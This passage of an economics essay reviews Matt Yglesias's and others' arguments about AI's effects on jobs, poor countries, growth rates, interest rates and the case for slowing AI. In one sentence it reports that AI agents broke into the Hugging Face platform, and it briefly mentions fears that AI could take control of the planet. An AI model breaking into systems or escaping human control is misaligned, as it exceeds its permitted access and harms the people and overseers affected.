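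Emigration would get harder at the same time. Yglesias thinks the best argument for admitting immigrants is that their work benefits the host country. If demand for labour collapsed, this argument would go "up in smoke", and voters would see newcomers as extra claimants on the welfare budget.

Poor countries would still have minerals to sell, but Yglesias thinks that could make matters worse. A government that lives off mining royalties already has little reason to develop the rest of the economy. If machines did the mining, it wouldn't need local workers either, only the legal authority to grant permits. Anyone who seized power would collect all the money, and he fears "endless rounds of violence and mass killing".

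Yglesias conceded that things might go better for poor countries, which have customers of their own and could use cheap AI in place of the expertise they now import. AI could also cut the cost of education, health care and infrastructure planning. He was still "not optimistic" and ended without offering a remedy.

Commenters at The Argument questioned an earlier step in his argument, asking what evidence there was that robots would soon make clothes more cheaply than workers in poor countries. Recent progress had been in handling text and images, and one reader pointed out that driving is much easier to automate than sewing. Others thought sweatshops would be among the last factories to automate because their wages are so low. Yglesias offered no cost figures for garment robots, so this part of his case depends on a forecast about robotics that he didn't defend.

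*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers a hypothetical robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year. The robot saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about fourteen years to become cheaper than the worker in Lilongwe. Low wages would delay the loss of the first rung, but wouldn't prevent it if robots kept getting cheaper.

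Some readers replied that robots this cheap would spread to poor countries too, as Chinese solar panels have. That would ease material poverty, but it wouldn't bring back the lost wages. A shirt factory in Bangladesh could install the robots and stay in business while employing hardly anyone. Who benefited would then depend on who owned the factory and whether the government taxed it.

Coefficient Giving reached a less bleak conclusion than Yglesias. Its model treats the economy as a long list of tasks that machines gradually take over, with poor countries some years behind rich ones. In the technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) derives the delay from the falling cost of automation. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country lags by about ten years. While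 rich economies are accelerating, that fixed delay widens the income gap.

In the central case, a ten-year delay in adopting AI leaves average incomes in developing countries, excluding China, at about a fifth of what they would have been after 25 years with immediate adoption. Poor countries still gain enormously in the model eventually. The result depends on assuming that AI will automate the whole economy, which would then grow by 18% a year. Coefficient Giving argues that full automation could bring even faster growth, but acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth.

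This happier ending depends on the model's assumption that poor countries will follow the same path as rich ones, only later. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. He added that the few that caught up had used low wages to break into export markets, and that AI might close that route. This is essentially Yglesias's argument. Latham-Proença conceded that the assumption was probably too optimistic.

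Both accounts assume that robots will take over most physical work. Latham-Proença accepted that the analysis would matter much less if robots didn't, because poor countries have many young workers and could specialise in physical goods for export. Yglesias expects AI to reach office work first. Until cheap robots arrived, an Ethiopian clothing factory would keep its advantage of low wages, and it could use AI to provide some of the engineering and management skills it lacks.

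## How much growth, and what it has to do with risk

How much there will be to share depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow, and growth forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more. Yglesias expects a transformation but doesn't give a growth rate in these posts. He connects growth with danger, because people who fear AI usually start from the belief that it will be enormously powerful.

### Explosive or modest growth

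Explosive growth is economic growth at least about ten times faster than today's. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by 30%, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

One of their arguments is that AI would let countries build workers. Today a country can invest in more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI could do people's jobs, investment would enlarge the workforce too, and the extra output would pay for still more AI workers. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs roughly $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year, provided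 AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Many people in the industry expect very fast growth sooner. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% within a decade. Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are improving very rapidly, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation.

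In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains how AI's abilities could improve very rapidly while economic growth stayed modest. He compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is the O-ring argument applied to the whole economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

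According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's figures, software is about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only a little to output. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones counts as half of the economy's inputs, he estimates that GDP would rise by 19%.

That 19% depends heavily on how easily plentiful inputs can stand in for scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, if a share s of inputs becomes unlimited and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). With s at one half and σ at 0.2, this gives 1.19, matching Jones's figure. If σ is 0.5 instead, output doubles. Nobody has observed an economy with unlimited cognitive labour, so the right value of σ is uncertain.

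The formula also gives a one-off gain and leaves out the effect of faster research. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over research as well as production, and growth still accelerated slowly. Output was 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and 19% higher by 2060, which works out to an extra half a percentage point of growth a year from 2026 to 2060. (The two 19% figures come from different calculations.)

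Jones thinks growth could be much faster, exceeding 5% a year, if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links. His fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. So they disagree largely about how soon machines will be able to do the last few tasks. Jones's article is much more cautious than Amodei's forecast. He finished it before he began working for Anthropic on 30 June 2026.

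The data so far can't settle how much growth AI will bring. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI has had only small effects on productivity and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Both camps could have predicted these findings for 2026.

Yglesias is somewhere between them. He calls AI transformative, but he also worries about bottlenecks, such as planning rules that would keep housing scarce while office work got cheaper. His forecast about jobs doesn't require explosive growth. In Jones's illustration, AI replaces every kind of thinking work, which goes further than eliminating white-collar jobs, yet output rises by less than a fifth. Mass job losses with modest growth would be the worst combination for Yglesias's hopes of abundance.

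### Three scenarios and a case of writer's block

In his May 2025 Slow Boring post, Yglesias described three possible futures. AI progress might slow sharply or fail to pan out. AI might bring a "normal" economic transformation with many benefits and many costs. Or it might lead quickly to a singularity, in which technology changes faster than people can follow, or to a global catastrophe. He wrote mainly about the normal transformation, because in that case how well governments handle the costs makes "a huge difference". He pointed out that house fires are no longer a major national problem, partly because governments organised fire departments and wrote building codes.

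By 18 February 2026 he found it harder to set the other two scenarios aside. Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* begins with an article he had wanted to write about teachers. American schools once employed many of the country's most ambitious women at low wages, because few other careers were open to them. As law, medicine and business opened to women, schools lost much of that talent. Yglesias thought that if AI reduced the demand for lawyers and accountants but couldn't replace a teacher in a classroom, some of that talent might return to teaching, and children would benefit.

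Yglesias gave up on the idea after hearing two objections. One was that the same technology might make a traditional education less valuable. The other, from the AI model Claude, was that better recruitment would take years to change the teaching workforce. By the time the accountant had become a good teacher, AI might be able to teach, or might have changed what children needed to learn. Yglesias concluded that nearly every policy question beyond the very short term now becomes an argument about where AI is heading.

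The economist Brad DeLong quoted and summarised the subscriber-only part of the post in his reply, *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*. According to DeLong, Yglesias doesn't know whether AI will plateau as "just another big-deal invention" or become a superintelligence that dominates the future. The first outcome might call for a programme to attract talented people into policing, while the second might mean that humans lose control of the planet.

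DeLong thought Yglesias had "half-drunk" the industry's Kool-Aid. He regarded language models as better ways of searching and recombining what humanity already knows, "our tools, not our masters". He also considered such upheaval normal. Since about 1875, he argued, technology has roughly doubled what people can produce every generation, but unevenly. About 80% of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, while the other 20% becomes at least five times as efficient and changes beyond recognition. The learned professions are now in that 20%. He called giving up "certainly not helpful", and so almost surely irrational.

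DeLong has the stronger argument about what to do. When we don't know which future is coming, we should choose policies that work in several of them. A short course that turns accountants into maths teachers costs little if AI stalls and helps if AI displaces accountants, and if everything is overturned the waste will hardly matter. Yglesias had made much the same point in 2025, when he focused on the scenario where good policy matters most. His doubts matter more for slow and expensive commitments, such as a seven-year training programme or a pension reform meant to last fifty years. They matter most if the third scenario is likely, because preventing a catastrophe requires entirely different policies. His doubts didn't paralyse him for long, since five months later he was arguing that AI would wipe out white-collar jobs.

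DeLong's case is weaker on what AI is. Moll and Imas, who share his doubts about a sudden economic revolution, wrote in September that the explosion in capabilities was already happening, and linked to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move. That is hard to reconcile with describing AI as a better way of searching a database. DeLong's history doesn't rule out another acceleration either, because the steady growth since 1875 began with one. By his estimates, technology advanced about 25% a century before the Industrial Revolution and 100% a century during it, and has advanced 2% a year since 1875, which compounds to more than 600% a century.

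### What safetyists should buy

In his post of 10 September 2026, Yglesias addressed a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had asked why people who fear an AI catastrophe don't bet on one. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. If that level is far below today's prices, the options are cheap and pay out only in a severe crash. They could keep the rest of their savings in shares, with the options as insurance.

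Cowen was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to greatly boost the economy but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that most disasters would have stages of "great worry and catastrophe" during which investors could profit. He suspected that the worriers didn't buy puts because deep down they didn't think things would be so bad.

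Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from safetyists was mostly bullish. Safetyists, as he uses the word, think AI's abilities will accelerate in a transformative way and that this brings a nontrivial chance of human extinction. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he did profitably, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't. Their policy advice is based on the danger, but the acceleration matters more for their investments. Optimists expect the same acceleration, so for an investor the opposite of the safetyist view is "it's all a bubble". Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that safetyists' views were so hard to tell apart from optimism, but he also blamed optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why those people didn't act as if the world were ending.

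His reply is right about extinction, since no asset can benefit an investor who is dead. But whether puts are worth buying depends on whether the market would crash first. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, and a safetyist sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before it expires. If four in five catastrophes would come without warning, the chance of collecting is 2% and the expected payout is $2,000. If four in five would cause a crash first, the chance is 8% and the expected payout is $8,000. So two people who are equally afraid of AI could reasonably disagree about whether to buy puts.

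Cowen thinks warnings are likely. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he argued that it was strange to foresee disaster yet assume that nobody else would notice as the evidence grew. Events the following month gave him some support. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, wrote that he thought little of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, because he had followed the subject since 2021. But AI agents had recently broken into the software platform Hugging Face, and the resignation became national news. Public alarm can evidently spread fast, though it is not the same as a stock market crash.

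Cowen also dismissed shares as evidence of belief, because their owners can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. That is a fair point about Nvidia, but Yglesias also described call options, recommended by some safetyists, that pay only if the whole market rises rapidly. These expire worthless in an ordinary year, so buying them is a real bet on transformation, though it isn't evidence that the buyer believes AI is dangerous.

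Interest rates might be a better test than share prices, because riches and extinction should both push them the same way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people save in order to spend later. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has less need to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money. In the simplest version,

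r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of consumption, and ρ is impatience, including the risk of dying. This σ measures how willing people are to shift spending over time, and is not the σ in Jones's problem. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 3% chance each year that everyone will die, ρ rises to about 4% and the rate to about 5%.

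Chow and colleagues consider the effect on share prices ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out. Transformative AI is therefore not necessarily good for shareholders, although Yglesias's argument assumes it is. Investors can lose money even if they are right about AI's power. Cowen reported that an AI-focused hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

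When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. One weakness of this inference is that people who face an uncertain future save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Yglesias's forecast would give many office workers a reason to do so. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

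Even given this argument, safetyists who put the usual amount into a pension should be able to explain why, which is a harder question than Cowen's. Put options pay out too late if the end comes suddenly, but people who save less can enjoy the money beforehand. One good answer, which fits Yglesias's picture, is that they will need the savings if AI is about to make their labour worthless.

Yglesias's two-part summary also leaves out people, such as Jones, who expect modest growth but still see serious danger. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break the chain. An AI superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab, even while the rest of the economy kept growing at 2%. Cowen expects AI to raise growth only from about 2% to 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in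 society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), but he can't infer from that forecast that the danger is small.

### Would slowing AI wreck the economy?

In the same September post, a reader who wanted an international agreement to slow AI asked whether such an agreement would burst the bubble and sink the economy. If so, politicians might feel they had to keep racing. Yglesias set governance aside and disputed the economics. As an example of partial equilibrium thinking, he cited people who notice that data centres account for a large share of recent growth, subtract that share, and conclude that the economy would barely have grown without them.

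Suppose an economy produces 1,000 one year and 1,020 the next, and data centres account for 15 of the extra 20. If we simply subtract those 15, growth without data centres would have been 0.5% instead of 2%. But the electricians, concrete and borrowed money had other possible uses. If they would otherwise have produced houses and factories worth 10, output would have reached 1,015 and growth would have been 1.5%. The data centres therefore added half a percentage point to growth, a third of the 1.5 points we get by subtraction.

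The best-known subtraction came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported his finding that American growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman didn't make the mistake Yglesias describes. Fortune noted that he also said interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the loss.

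Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, made a fuller estimate using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because he assumes 75% of it goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The economy was also close to full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back housing and other investment. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

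In the model, losing both the boom and the share-price gains lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". Furman warns that this is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. But the result supports Yglesias's answer and weakens the case that politicians have to keep racing to protect the economy.

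The larger cost of an AI slowdown could be delayed growth. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, a delay of a few years would reduce output only slightly for decades. By Aschenbrenner's, each year of delay could mean missing a 30% rise in output, but AI powerful enough to produce that growth is also what safetyists fear most.

A caption in Yglesias's post says that resources now devoted to AI "would not otherwise sit idle". That is usually true when other employers want them and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to support spending. It wasn't true after 2008, when weak demand left millions of people out of work, as Yglesias argued in 2015. A sudden loss of confidence could also leave people out of work. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens calculates that if share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30, households would lose $10 trillion of wealth and cut their spending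 by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. The Federal Reserve could offset a shock of that size by cutting rates, unless it was too worried about inflation to act quickly. The damage would be greater if falling prices also bankrupted lenders, because builders who wanted to hire electricians let go from AI projects couldn't borrow to pay them.

Some resources would sit idle even in a well-managed slowdown. An electrician can move from a data centre to a block of flats within weeks, but a half-finished data centre is hard to turn into homes. Many of the specialised factories that lost orders would be abroad, where most of the equipment comes from.
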